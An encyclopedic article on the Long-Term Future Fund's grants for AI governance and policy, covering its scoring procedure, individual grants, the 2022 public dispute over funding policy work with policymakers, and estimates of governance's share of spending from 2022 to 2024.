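# Long-Term Future Fund grants to AI governance and policy researchers

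## The fund and its first governance grants, 2017 to 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a donor-funded grant programme that ran from 2017 to August 2026. It aimed to reduce catastrophic risks, in its later years mostly those from artificial intelligence, and made more than 820 grants, most of them small, worth just under $35 million in total. The LTFF was part of EA Funds, which ran several such programmes for donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Effective Ventures hosted EA Funds at first, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later took over.

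Most of the fund's recent money went to technical AI safety, research that aims to make AI systems themselves safe. A smaller part went to AI governance, the study and making of the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Some governance grants paid for policy research. Others paid people to study or to move into policy careers, and a few supported work with officials and legislators.

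Individual donors and a handful of large funders supplied the Long-Term Future Fund's money. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), fund managers Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh estimated that about 40% had historically come from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

### Who decided, and how

A small committee of fund managers chose the grants. In December 2020 it consisted of five volunteers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Gleave and Bergal had joined that year, when the fund sought people with backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Bergal became chair in February 2021 and soon held the role alongside a job at Open Philanthropy. Bergal (2023) writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that managers typically spent three to ten hours a week on the fund.

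The committee mainly served applicants whom larger funders passed over. Habryka explained in a public question session that December that Open Philanthropy rarely made grants below about $300,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Many donors also disliked giving to individuals and very new organisations, partly because such gifts often earned no tax deduction. CEA had the legal arrangements to make tax-deductible grants to people without charity status, so the LTFF could pay a student, an independent researcher or someone changing fields. In the November 2020 round, all but one of the grants went to individuals.

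Each application went to one manager, the "principal investigator", who looked into its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and then scored it from −5 to +5, with zero meaning no impact. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average exceeded the funding bar, which was 2.5 in December 2020 and changed several times afterwards. Zhang and Parikh cautioned in the Long-Term Future Fund account that the scores were precise only near the bar. Managers mostly tried to judge whether an application would clear it, and spent little effort separating very good applications from good ones.

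Because the fund averaged its managers' scores, one manager with a strong view could change the outcome. Suppose four managers score an application 5, 2, 2 and 2. Three of them would reject it on their own, but the average is 2.75 and the grant is approved. The fund's team defended this in the 2020 session, saying an "excited minority" should be able to carry a grant the majority would not have made. A manager who expected real harm could also block a project that a colleague strongly supported, since changing one of the 2s to −3 lowers the average to 1.5. This practice came from the scoring method, and the fund had no written rule that one manager's enthusiasm was enough. One manager said in the same session that the fund still wanted to review grants with widely differing scores to see whether it should seek more consensus or back anything that at least one manager was excited about.

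In practice, applications often received few scores to average. By 2023 a single manager evaluated most applications, with the chair as a second reader, and Bergal described a shift from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". A former manager who replied to Bergal's essay thought that part-time work had also made the funding insular, because managers who were short of time relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions, which favoured applicants they already knew. Several of the early policy grants went to such applicants.

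### Growth, and the grants nobody published

In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The share of applications funded rose from roughly 16% to 30%, while the average grant stayed between $30,000 and $40,000.

Bergal credited much of the fund's increased reach to its switch in 2021 from three fixed application rounds a year to accepting applications at any time. New money made the growth possible. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, through another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By the end of the year the LTFF had secured two more large grants, and Bergal expected that small donors alone would not be enough to support it from then on.

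The fund was known for public payout reports that listed each period's grants and explained the decisions at length, which some applicants found off-putting. In their *November 2020* (2020) report, the fund's managers acknowledged the problem and announced their first anonymous grant, up to $40,000 for a doctoral student in technical AI safety. They published the amount and purpose but withheld the name. Because donors could not check the decision themselves, the managers asked an outside researcher, Rohin Shah, to review it. The fund could also pass an application to private donors who published nothing.

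In 2021 the fund went further and made public reporting optional, so a grant could go unlisted. Bergal's reason was that this would attract good applicants who would otherwise not apply. Later, because managers were overwhelmed by applications, Bergal also stopped requiring detailed payout reports, and the fund moved to a database of grants. Bergal accepted that both decisions would leave the public knowing less, but thought this was worthwhile because the fund could make more good grants. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money the managers recommended went to grants that were never listed publicly. Any count of governance grants after 2021 is therefore incomplete, and there is no way to tell how many of the unlisted grants concerned policy.

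### Policy grants in 2019

The largest grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report gave Jess Whittlestone $75,080 in salary for a year of policy research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in Cambridge. She wanted to study how present-day AI policy affects the long term. Automated surveillance might entrench authoritarian rule, for instance, and disinformation might weaken a society's ability to deal with other threats. She planned to begin with UK policy, where she had contacts, and to spend about 30% of her time on machine learning courses.

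Habryka wrote the case for the grant, but he said that other managers were keener and that the fund might not have made it if the decision had been his alone. They trusted Whittlestone's judgement from years of work around effective altruism, including her early articles for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Habryka liked her blog and one paper in particular, which argued that general principles of AI ethics are of little use until someone explains how to trade them off, for example when better public services require more personal data. But he did not know how such papers would improve a debate that he thought companies conducted largely for the sake of their reputations, and he doubted that he could tell good attempts from bad ones in advance. He was ready to fund her conceptual work again, but did not expect to be able to recommend funding work aimed mainly at influencing public conversation.

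Habryka had stronger doubts about the field than about the applicant. In an addendum on an article by the heads of CFI and its sister centre, he wrote that his starting assumption was that "there is no good AI regulation a government could establish today". His example was the article's suggestion that a legal requirement for explainable decisions would draw money towards more transparent systems. He replied that nobody yet knew how to define an explanation for a system built on masses of correlations, so companies would either ignore such a rule or suffer real damage from it. He also worried that attaching long-term risks to disputes that already divided the public, such as job losses from automation, could make later agreement harder.

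The point about definitions is a good argument against that particular requirement, but it gives much less support to the general claim, which Habryka offered as a "naive prior" and tested on only two examples, explainability and a ban on autonomous weapons. A rule about who must report what to a regulator, for example, would not need a theory of explanation. His position shows how sceptical of regulation one of the fund's most active managers was at the time, though the fund still paid for the research.

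The fund supported Whittlestone's work with two more small grants. In November 2020 it paid $4,455 to move a research assistant, Sam Clarke, from New Zealand to Cambridge to work with her on the "mid-term" effects of AI. By spring 2021 she was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also in Cambridge, where she and Shahar Avin received $6,917 for an assistant on a project about the lessons of COVID-19.

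Two other researchers funded in the August 2019 round worked on subjects close to AI policy. David Manheim received $30,000 to model how states and companies might behave as AI systems grow more powerful. Habryka had a low opinion of academic international relations and little enthusiasm for the project, but he trusted Manheim to choose worthwhile work. Sören Mindermann received $36,982 in addition to a doctoral stipend at Oxford, where Allan Dafoe, head of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), was to co-supervise the strategy side of the degree. Habryka again based his support more on the people than on the programme, as he was "not currently very excited" about GovAI's work.

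The fund also supported work in and around the British government that was not specific to AI. In the same Long-Term Future Fund report, Toner described a $60,000 grant to HIPE, a volunteer group that helped civil servants have more useful careers. The grant covered part of the cost of a full-time staff member in the Cabinet Office. Toner took the department's offer to provide a desk and cover some overheads as a sign that HIPE was reaching the right people, but noted that HIPE had no robust way to measure its impact.

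Later that year, the LTFF funded the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a cross-party group in the UK Parliament. In an article quoted by CSER, the students behind the group said they had formed it with academics, industry leaders and members of both Houses to counter "political short-termism" and to focus on extreme technological risks. The EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* reports that the group had received over $60,000 from EA Funds by June 2022, citing the LTFF's November 2019 payout report. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $250,000 by the same date, so the LTFF was the smaller funder.

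The secretariat of the APPG for Future Generations published an impact report for 2020 and 2021, partly to show LTFF donors how their money had been used. Its author had expected to report that people were discussing the group's ideas but that nothing significant had changed yet, and wrote with some pride that progress had been faster. This is a grantee's judgement of its own work, and other funders would in any case deserve much of the credit. The report's proposals included a UK commissioner for future generations, a joint parliamentary committee, and a duty on public bodies to consider wellbeing goals when buying goods and services. AI became more prominent later, when the group told Founders Pledge, which advises donors, that it hoped to research and hold events on risks from large language models.

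### Legal research and a new institute

By the December 2020 question session, the managers had turned down several policy projects. The Long-Term Future Fund team said that some were excellent and came from experienced professionals, but were only loosely related to the long-term future. The fund could not legally support political campaigns. One manager also listed careless contact with policymakers among the ways a project could do lasting harm, a concern that led to open argument in 2022.

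Toner was more hopeful about research done alongside the people who would use it. In November 2020 the fund gave Nick Hollman $24,000 to study the long-term challenges of AI in the courts, together with an organisation that advised the Indian Supreme Court. Toner expected contact with practitioners to keep the research relevant, and saw the grant as a test of what the Legal Priorities Project, a new research group, could make possible.

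Within months, the project received a much larger grant, $135,000, to hire two legal researchers and an operations worker, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. Daniel Eth, a temporary fund manager, admired its research agenda and thought that its members' credentials would help with officials and legal scholars. He was less sure that it could influence policymakers through academic research, as it hoped to, because in his experience of policy "principled academic arguments are rarely causal", even when politicians cite them afterwards. He supported the grant because the idea was plausible, the downside looked small, and even a failure would teach funders something about a new area.

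GovAI received the fund's largest governance grant that summer. It had been a research centre within Oxford University until Dafoe took a senior post at the AI company DeepMind and could no longer run it there. The applicants planned to turn it into an independent nonprofit under Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel. They asked for $257,000 to cover three months of Markus Anderljung's time while he set it up, the salaries of the first two hires, and legal and other costs. Another funder provided $80,000 and the LTFF paid the remaining $177,000.

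Bergal valued GovAI mostly for the people it had trained, and guessed that its link to a university had attracted some who would not have joined an ordinary nonprofit. The main doubt about the grant was that GovAI might lose some of its prestige by becoming independent. Bergal had also learned from GovAI's reports on China's AI plans and on the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to sharing extreme profits. Two years earlier, Habryka had been unexcited by GovAI. Under the fund's procedure, a good deal depended on which manager took up an application, so the difference need not reflect new evidence about GovAI.

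The same July 2021 report includes a much smaller policy grant of $1,571 to Fabio Haenel, who had a master's degree in international relations and wanted to work on policy for emerging technologies. The grant paid for a two-week summer school in science diplomacy. The head of EA Funds had met Haenel and formed a good impression, and Bergal left the rest to Haenel's judgement because the sum was so small.

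The new GovAI came into being, and the LTFF was soon paying for research there. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, reported a two-year grant to Noemi Dreksler for surveys of what the public and experts think about AI. Her plans included surveying public opinion in several countries, analysing a survey of AI researchers, and surveying economists, which interested Bergal most. Bergal also liked the idea of one person specialising in surveys, because that person could become fast at them and others could then get data easily when a decision depended on it.

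The size of Dreksler's grant is uncertain. The December 2021 report lists it as $99,550.89. *Grants*, a list from the ARM Fund, which the LTFF's grantmaking team launched in December 2023, shows $231,608 for what appears to be the same two years of surveys. A later top-up would account for the difference, but neither source records one.

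## The 2022 dispute over work with policymakers

The managers' wariness of policy projects became a public argument on 12 August 2022, when Sam Hilton posted *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* on the EA Forum as weeatquince (2022). Hilton argued that the LTFF invited policy applications but almost never funded them.

Hilton had received money from the fund twice. He had made HIPE's successful application in the August 2019 round. The November 2019 payout report lists a $62,000 grant to him for the parliamentary group on future generations (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). He helped run that group's secretariat, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*.

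### Hilton's evidence

Hilton found only one grant for influencing policy in the fund's payout reports, and the fund's managers told him about at least one more that they had not written up. He also knew of five applicants the fund had rejected: someone at an established think tank, three groups that wanted to start think tanks or something similar, and a group planning a mass campaign. All five seemed competent to him, and one later got money from FTX, the cryptocurrency company whose founder was then funding a large grant programme.

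Five rejections are weak evidence of a bias against policy, because the fund rejected most applications of every kind. At its overall 2020 acceptance rate of about 16%, all five applications would be rejected roughly 42% of the time, and at the 2022–23 rate of 30%, about 17% of the time. Hilton called his evidence circumstantial and acknowledged that the rejected projects might have done more harm than good. He also thought things might have improved since he wrote his notes, which had been sitting in an email chain for a long time.

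Ordinary selectiveness does not as easily explain the feedback applicants passed on to Hilton. Some had heard that the fund saw serious risks in their project but could not say what they were. Others had heard that an anonymous person had vetoed them, or that new policy projects were too risky in general. One worry was that a project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the managers came to dislike it. LTFF staff had also told him directly that they held policy work to a higher standard.

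Hilton suspected that funders, in trying to avoid harm, had overlooked the harm of doing nothing. A grant can make a project safer, for instance by paying for a good communications person. Some projects exist to reduce risk, such as one that helped academics deal with policymakers. And a funder who waits may miss a moment when governments are ready to listen, as they were during COVID-19. Hilton also disagreed with funders about who was safe to back. They seemed to prefer very senior people they knew well, but he thought senior people often had political baggage, while junior people attracted less attention.

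He advised policy applicants to stop applying to the LTFF and try other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He asked the managers to state any higher bar on their website.

### Bergal's reply

Bergal answered the same day in the comments on weeatquince's post and confirmed much of what he had suspected. She wrote that the fund regularly paid for policy research, giving GovAI and people doing doctorates on AI governance as examples, but that her bar for work involving contact with policymakers was "much higher". She could think of three such grants in the past year, two of them for new projects. One of the three grantees had asked the fund not to report the grant publicly.

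Those two new projects show that the fund did back policy start-ups, contrary to the suspicion that it never had. But three grants in a year is still very few, given that the Long-Term Future Fund reported 34 grantees for the last months of 2021 alone.

She accepted several of Hilton's other points as roughly true. She gave a lot of weight to policy experience, though she thought requiring 20 years of it would be too much. The fund was stricter with organisations than with other projects, because an organisation tends to carry on even after a funder decides it is not worth supporting. The fund had also turned down projects, in policy and elsewhere, after someone shared information or a bad impression in confidence, without telling the applicants who or what had led to the decision.

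Bergal was describing her own approach. She wrote that the LTFF "acts more like a collection of fund managers than a single entity", and she did not want to speak for the others. But she suspected that many of them also had a high bar, and she thought her opinion had strongly influenced past decisions. As chair, she also chose which manager evaluated each application. Policy applicants therefore faced a stricter standard in practice, whether or not the fund had a formal rule.

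They had little way of knowing this in advance. The fund asked on its website for projects in "policy analysis, advocacy" and other areas, and in December 2021 an EA Funds employee had written in an online post that "we'd be excited to consider grants related to policy and politics". Habryka pointed out that the website did not mention "policy advocacy" as such. Hilton replied that a casual reader could easily read it that way. He was right, and the fund could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding a sentence.

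### The four risks

Bergal listed four ways in which a project that dealt with policymakers could do harm:

- It could push for a policy that turned out to be harmful.
- It could make an important issue partisan, so that people took sides on it by party.
- It could leave policymakers thinking that people who care about the long-term future are unrealistic, incompetent or unpleasant to work with.
- It could "take up the space", so that anyone who later wanted to raise long-term concerns with a government would feel obliged to work through the existing project.

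The next day Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several effective altruist funders, argued that they overrated all four, at least in Western democracies. On harmful policies, Moss said that lobbyists, officials, think tanks and the media already try to influence every proposal, and that hardly anything becomes law without support from many sides. He argued that this process often weakens good ideas but also stops many bad ones.

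On partisanship, Moss cited Carrick Flynn, who had just run for Congress as a Democrat on themes from effective altruism, with the support of two of the party's largest donors. Moss thought this was among the riskiest things the movement had ever tried, but concern for the long-term future had not become a party issue. A single campaign that ended in a primary is weak evidence, since Republicans never had to run against Flynn, and Moss admitted that it was too early to tell.

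Bergal largely conceded these two points. She agreed that most grants were very unlikely to lead to harmful policies or partisanship, and that the danger came mainly from unusually effective projects.

Bergal conceded less about reputational damage. Moss had argued that an incompetent advocate would make little progress and therefore do little damage. In Bergal's experience, people who want to meet policymakers often manage to, and the policymakers form an impression of them whether or not the policy advances. Hers is the better argument, because a bad meeting can make an official less willing to see the next visitor even if no legislation results.

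Moss doubted that one small group could crowd out others when governments have so many points of entry. Bergal agreed that there was more than one channel and that the problem was not specific to policy. In other projects, she had seen newcomers assume that someone was already doing the work, or feel awkward about starting a rival.

Moss also objected to how funders weighed such risks. In the cases Moss knew, grantmakers seldom set out how a project might cause harm, how likely the harm was and how it compared with the benefits. In these cases they also almost never asked who policymakers would listen to instead of the applicant. Bergal replied that the managers had limited time and should spend it on projects with an unusually large potential benefit. Moss accepted that a full risk analysis was too much to expect of EA Funds, but did not think its absence justified "an extreme version of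 the precautionary principle".

### What to ask governments for

The four risks mattered less to Bergal's decisions than the long argument about them suggests. She told Moss that none of the rejected projects she remembered had seemed to offer a large benefit, so even a modest risk counted against them. Many were for AI policy work, and she thought the field did not yet have very good concrete requests to make of policymakers.

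For support she linked to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Muehlhauser described hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field about "intermediate goals", meaning changes that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. They agreed on very little, and could not settle which goals would do more good than harm, or even whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. If nobody knows whether a policy would help, it makes sense to pay for research before paying someone to promote it.

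Muehlhauser also wrote that agreement had been harder to reach on AI than on biosecurity. In the 2022 thread, LTFF manager Linch Zhang thought that people were much less confused about biosecurity policy than about AI policy, and would have been happy to see someone push for parts of the Apollo report, a set of American proposals for biological defence. Habryka, another LTFF manager, agreed.

In a follow-up on 2 September, Hilton pointed out that none of the applications he knew of had focused on AI. Bergal had given a reason for rejecting AI policy projects, but Hilton had been asking about other projects. He thought they had misunderstood each other.

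Hilton estimated that the danger from AI was about three times the danger from biological and unknown risks combined, but that UK policy work could address those other risks about six times more easily. By these estimates, policy work on the other risks would do about twice as much good. He added that if the managers thought AI was a thousand times more pressing, that might explain their decisions, and they should say so.

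Hilton also disputed the claim about AI. He said that in two years of policy work he had never run short of low-risk things to ask for, and he mentioned a database of more than 250 policy proposals on existential risk. His examples for AI were caution in military uses and incentives for government to hire competent staff who understood the risks. The number of proposals does not show that any of them would do much good, though, and Hilton's view on that question was close to Bergal's. He had already told her that he was fairly sceptical of AI-focused policy work, and he now wrote that in the UK it had only a minimal chance of reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

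Bergal did not answer the follow-up in the thread. Hilton later published a long list of policy projects, mostly outside the United States, that he thought donors should fund.

### Habryka's doubts

Habryka described himself as probably the manager most sceptical of policy work, and his reasons differed from Bergal's. He doubted the value of doing policy analysis inside government and of plans to "get smarter people into government". He had seen such efforts fail a good number of times, and many of the policy people he interviewed told him it was hard to think clearly inside government institutions. He also thought it was somewhat uncooperative for a movement to seek power by placing its own people in government, and that doing so was bad for the movement's thinking.

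Hilton replied that neither he nor the other applicants he knew of had proposed anything like this. Habryka apologised for giving that impression. The 2019 HIPE grant came closer to what Habryka had in mind, though it was meant to support people already working in government.

The two men also remembered an earlier interview differently. Hilton had described an hour of questions such as whether all policy work was a waste of time. Habryka called this a strawman. He said he had asked how the project would overcome obstacles that many people in policy report, and that he asked AI alignment researchers similar questions. He admitted framing those questions more optimistically, because he had more faith in some alignment research and thought a bad alignment project would do less damage. Hilton apologised for any misrepresentation and amended his post.

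Bergal thought this style of interview could put off potential allies, and she did not defend it as general practice. She had chosen Habryka for this application because she expected Hilton in particular to be open to a frank discussion. As far as she could recall, Habryka had been the main evaluator for almost none of the fund's policy-related grants. That may be true of her own time at the fund, but in 2019 he had written the case for Whittlestone's policy research.

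Habryka also wrote that he didn't think "we've had really any policy successes" for the long-term future. Another commenter, Kirsten, replied that hardly anyone had funded such work. Habryka pointed to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that had received Open Philanthropy's largest grant to date, and to at least $20 million for other policy projects. Kirsten conceded the point. Zhang worried that Habryka was implying a higher bar for policy than the managers, himself included, used.

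Habryka said that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish a write-up, so the managers often referred good ones to private funders. The Long-Term Future Fund's report for late 2021, which came out six days after Hilton's post, is a partial check on this claim. Two grantees had asked for no public report, and the managers had referred two grants, worth $110,000 together, to private funders. These numbers are small even if all of the cases concerned policy.

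Habryka also saw the wish for secrecy as some evidence that policy projects were adversarial. This evidence is weak, since an adviser to politicians from several parties might keep a funder's name out of the news simply to avoid looking partisan.

### Outside advice and the question of a veto

For borderline policy grants, Bergal relied heavily on other people who worked in policy. They knew things she did not, and she thought they had a stake in the decision because a badly run project could damage their own work. But they disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, and she acknowledged that the choice of adviser made a big difference.

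Hilton warned that if a manager consults several experts and drops a project when any one of them objects, the standard can end up far stricter than any single expert would set. If each adviser independently approved half of all projects, two advisers would both approve a quarter of them, and four would all approve only one in sixteen.

Habryka at first thought that Hilton meant vetoes among the managers, and replied that the fund generally made a grant if one of them was excited about it. Once Hilton explained that he meant outsiders, Habryka said that the managers rarely consulted more than one or two, which would limit the effect. But he conceded that in policy and in work on biological risks, the managers probably would not fund a project if the expert they asked was negative about it, and that they might consult more experts about policy than about other subjects. Outsiders had no formal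 veto, but a policy applicant could still lose a grant because of one person's doubts.

### The managers' own experience

The fund needed outside advice partly because few of its managers had worked in policy. A commenter, aogara, noted under weeatquince's post that all four managers listed on the fund's website had computer science degrees and none had policy experience. The website was out of date, and Bergal replied that Rebecca Kagan was now a fund manager. Aogara welcomed the news because Kagan had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns.

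Another commenter, Jordan Schneider, wanted the fund to hire more such people, and pointed out that someone who understands Congress may be unable to judge a project aimed at one part of the executive branch or at another country. Zhang thought this made hiring even harder, and doubted that managers with a policy background would approve more policy grants, because Zhang had more of a forecasting background than the other managers but was no keener on forecasting projects. Aogara mostly agreed, but still expected people who had chosen to work in policy to have a higher opinion of policy work than outsiders did.

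Kagan left the fund before settling the question. In an August 2023 comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Kagan explained that work on the Effective Ventures board after FTX collapsed had left too little time for the fund. Kagan had come to see the funding as insular and poorly supervised, and later chose not to return.

The same comment suggests another reason why new policy groups did badly. New organisations with large budgets and projects with unfamiliar strategies took especially long to evaluate, so busy managers found it easier to fund individuals and relied on Open Philanthropy's view of an applicant. A policy start-up would have been at a disadvantage even if every manager had been enthusiastic about policy.

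The managers still expected technical expertise to matter most. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session that Zhang (2023) introduced, one manager wanted Bergal's successor as chair to have a deep technical background, above all in AI alignment, because the fund made more grants there than in other technical fields. When asked what kinds of application the fund received too rarely, a manager cited "well-thought out" AI governance projects.

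## Governance grants from 2022 to 2024 and their share of the money

Between January 2022 and March 2024, the LTFF paid out 468 grants worth about $17.5 million. Of these, 31 were clearly for AI governance, and they totaled about $944,000, or 5.4% of the money. The largest was $401,537 to GovAI in April 2022, for the salaries and overheads of a new academic research group. The other 30 averaged about $18,000, roughly half the fund's average grant.

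The fund's reasons for most of these grants are unknown. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the first sixteen months, and a report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covers the next eleven. The two reports explain 22 decisions at length, only one of which, a grant to Gabriel Mukobi, was clearly for governance. For the other grants, they give a line or two about the purpose, usually taken from the application.

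### What the grants bought

Six research grants accounted for 60% of the money that clearly went to governance in the eleven months from May 2023. Two went to Kristy Loke, $10,000 to finish a GovAI project on the state of AI development and $50,000 for six months of work with Fynn Heide on AI development and engagement with AI safety. Morgan Simpson received $32,653 for two white papers and a series of case studies on what the ARM Fund describes as AI safety infrastructure and legal instruments to contain technical knowledge. An anonymous researcher received $8,000 to study how governments could improve export restrictions on AI chips.

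Carson Ezell received $8,673 for two part-time projects aimed at AI companies. Ezell planned to confirm with people at the companies that the problems the projects addressed were still unsolved, then write proposals that the companies' governance teams could cite as reasonable. Such research could affect how companies behave without any contact with officials.

Some of the earlier research grants were very small. In March 2023 the fund paid an anonymous group $1,200 for 40 hours of work to finish a paper on governing AI through control of computing power. John Bridge received $3,000 to study whether the Windfall Clause could work internationally. Alexander Lintz received a much larger grant of $69,940 for six months of summarising and coordinating work across AI governance and strategy.

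The fund's upskilling grants included $7,000 for Rafael Andersson Lipcsey to study the economic governance of AI for four months and $17,220 for Conor McGlynn to prepare for a doctorate in science and technology policy at Harvard. A machine learning specialist who wanted to move into governance received $2,732 for an online course in public policy. The fund also gave Jan-Willem van Putten $68,750 for an EU technology policy fellowship with about ten trainees.

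Other grants covered living costs at a particular step in a career. One person received $7,700 to take an unpaid AI governance internship at the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. Another received $9,675 to supplement their income while doing research at a think tank in Washington, and a third received $12,000 for two months' living expenses while waiting to join an American think tank. Without such a grant, someone with no savings might be unable to take the post. It is hard to tell whether the posts led to useful careers. In the comments on the April 2023 report, a Long-Term Future Fund manager said that internal checks suggested upskilling grants were often useful, but the fund had not yet published any data.

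Only one of the clear governance grants after April 2023 was mainly for work with policymakers. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, received $24,484 to hold events with politicians, journalists and experts such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in order to "inform and influence policymaking".

Palisade Research, a new organisation, received $98,000 for technical and policy work. Its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked on information security at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. He planned to research AI's offensive capabilities and build two or three demonstrations for policymakers in time for Senator Chuck Schumer's effort to pass an AI bill. Parikh, who wrote the case for the grant in the report by Bergal and colleagues, was generally sceptical of people who went into policy-related work without first holding lower-stakes positions in similar areas. Ladish overcame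 this doubt by taking the risks seriously and planning with more experienced policy professionals. The high bar that Bergal described in 2022 evidently did not require applicants to have had a policy career.

The fund had also paid for lobbying on a subject other than AI. In June 2022 it supported Solomon Sia's work on US rules for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Sia planned to talk to users, industry experts and contacts at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets. The size of the grant is uncertain because the April 2023 report lists $138,000 but gives $71,000 in Zhang's explanation. Zhang was impressed by Sia's knowledge of technology regulation, which was rare in effective altruism, but a year later was still "a bit confused" about how happy to be with the result.

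### Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree

The fund gave Mukobi $40,680 for nine months of tuition at Stanford, starting in September 2023. He was taking a master's degree in computer science and focusing on technical AI governance, which in his case meant safety research that could make governance measures more effective.

He had perfect grades as an undergraduate at Stanford, had already taken six graduate-level courses, and had done difficult technical internships. He had also started and led the university's AI alignment group. Some managers were sceptical of the research he proposed, but did not think this mattered much for a grant meant to build his skills. They were also unsure how valuable it was to fund master's degrees in general.

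To decide, the managers compared Mukobi with applicants near the funding bar who had completed MATS, a training programme for technical AI safety researchers. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at finding his own strategic directions and staying motivated. A master's course also offered more social support than independent research, and he already knew Stanford. The degree would help him whether he went on to a doctorate or into policy. However, he might get less mentoring relevant to alignment than MATS graduates funded to continue their work.

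Mukobi later reported that the grant had let him study and do research instead of working part-time jobs. He produced several publications, which received favourable media coverage, and four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to accepted him. He finished in March instead of June, so he did not need all the money. These are good results, but a student with his record would probably have done well without the grant. The best evidence of its effect is the time he did not have to spend on part-time jobs.

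Zhang and colleagues warned that the grants they chose to describe were probably not typical. The comparison with MATS still shows that governance applicants had to compete with people training for technical research. Mukobi, who had a computer science degree and technical internships, was well placed to do so, but a lawyer or former official would have been harder to compare with technical trainees.

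### What happened when the bar rose

By 2022 the fund had lowered its funding bar from 2.5 to 2.0. It raised the bar back to 2.5 in November 2022, after the money available for long-term projects fell. Bergal estimated that the higher bar would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year.

In July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, after spending about that much each month in the spring. Of the grants that met the minimum score for funding, the managers put roughly the lowest-scoring 40% on hold. The minimum was 2.9 by August and peaked around September. Donations and matching money from Open Philanthropy then let the managers lower it to about its early 2023 level by summer 2024. The acceptance rate fell from 37.4% to 19.3% between the two payout periods.

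In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictional grants to show donors what these numbers meant in practice. Parikh ranked six months of real applications by average score and sorted them into tiers, according to how much money the fund would need to reach them. Zhang and Parikh then picked applications at random from each tier, and Zhang blended them into invented ones. Four of the twenty examples concerned AI governance:

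- **$50,000 for a technology policy consultant** to spend six months advising on a new existential risk division at an American think tank. The fund would have paid for this with only $1 million to spend over six months, so it was above the 2.9 bar.
- **$2,500 for a governance researcher with legal expertise** to spend two weeks on a paper about antitrust law and cooperation between AI companies on safety. This would have cleared the 2.5 bar, but might have failed at 2.9.
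- **$50 an hour for a cybersecurity PhD graduate** to learn about AI safety and study security questions in AI governance. This was in the same tier as the antitrust paper.
- **$75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security** with a concentration on AI and geopolitics. This fell below even the 2.0 bar, and the fund would have needed about $10 million over six months to reach it.

Four examples are too few to show how the managers ranked governance as a whole, especially as Zhang and Parikh stressed that the quality of the applicant mattered a great deal. But the think tank project did better than most of the technical projects on the list, so governance work was not necessarily the first to be cut when money was short. The master's degree that fell short of the bar was broadly similar to the one the fund paid for Mukobi to take at about the time the bar was highest, though Mukobi's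 cost a little over half as much.

The actual grants are consistent with this. Four of the eleven clear governance grants in the later payout period were awarded in September 2023, and they made up nearly half the money. But some of these decisions may have been made before the bar peaked, since an award can come some time after the managers score an application.

### How large a share went to governance

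The fund did not publish what share of its money went to governance. When a donor asked for a breakdown by cause in 2023, a fund manager replied in the comments on the April 2023 report that there was no good one yet. The only way to get a figure is to go through the grant descriptions and count.

The narrow count below includes grants whose descriptions name AI governance, policy or regulation, or a project that plainly belongs to the field, such as Loke's work at GovAI. The broad count adds grants that were partly about governance or that have vague descriptions. These include the grant to Palisade, the top-up for "long-term relevant research" at the Washington think tank, $15,000 for a tool to help anonymous whistleblowers prove their credentials, and $33,000 for AI safety teaching and a China–West workshop at the University of Hong Kong. Both counts use the full amount of each grant and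 exclude policy work on biological risks, Sia's lobbying and general support for AI safety groups.

| Payout period | All grants paid | Narrow count | Broad count | Broad count plus all unpublished grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 grants, $12.16 million | 20 grants (6.1%), $728,858 (6.0%) | 32 grants (9.8%), $1,116,996 (9.2%) | 84 grants (25.7%), $2.53 million (20.8%) |
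| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 grants, $5,363,105 | 11 grants (7.8%), $215,404 (4.0%) | 18 grants (12.8%), $414,320 (7.7%) | 31 grants (22.0%), $944,139 (17.6%) |

Some of these grants could be classified differently. For example, the description of Loke's $50,000 grant does not mention governance, and leaving it out would lower the narrow share for 2023–24 to 3.1%. The managers' own labels give some support to the count. The ARM Fund published a selection of twelve past grants and listed Simpson's research under policy, along with a $2,500 grant to Sage Bergerson for work on access to computing power. The selection can't be used to estimate the overall share, because the fund chose those grants to show to donors.

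The last column adds the unlisted grants. The later period had 13, worth a total of $529,819. If all of them were for governance, the broad total would rise from $414,320 to $944,139, or 17.6% of the $5,363,105 paid out. If half the unlisted money went to governance, the share would be 12.7%.

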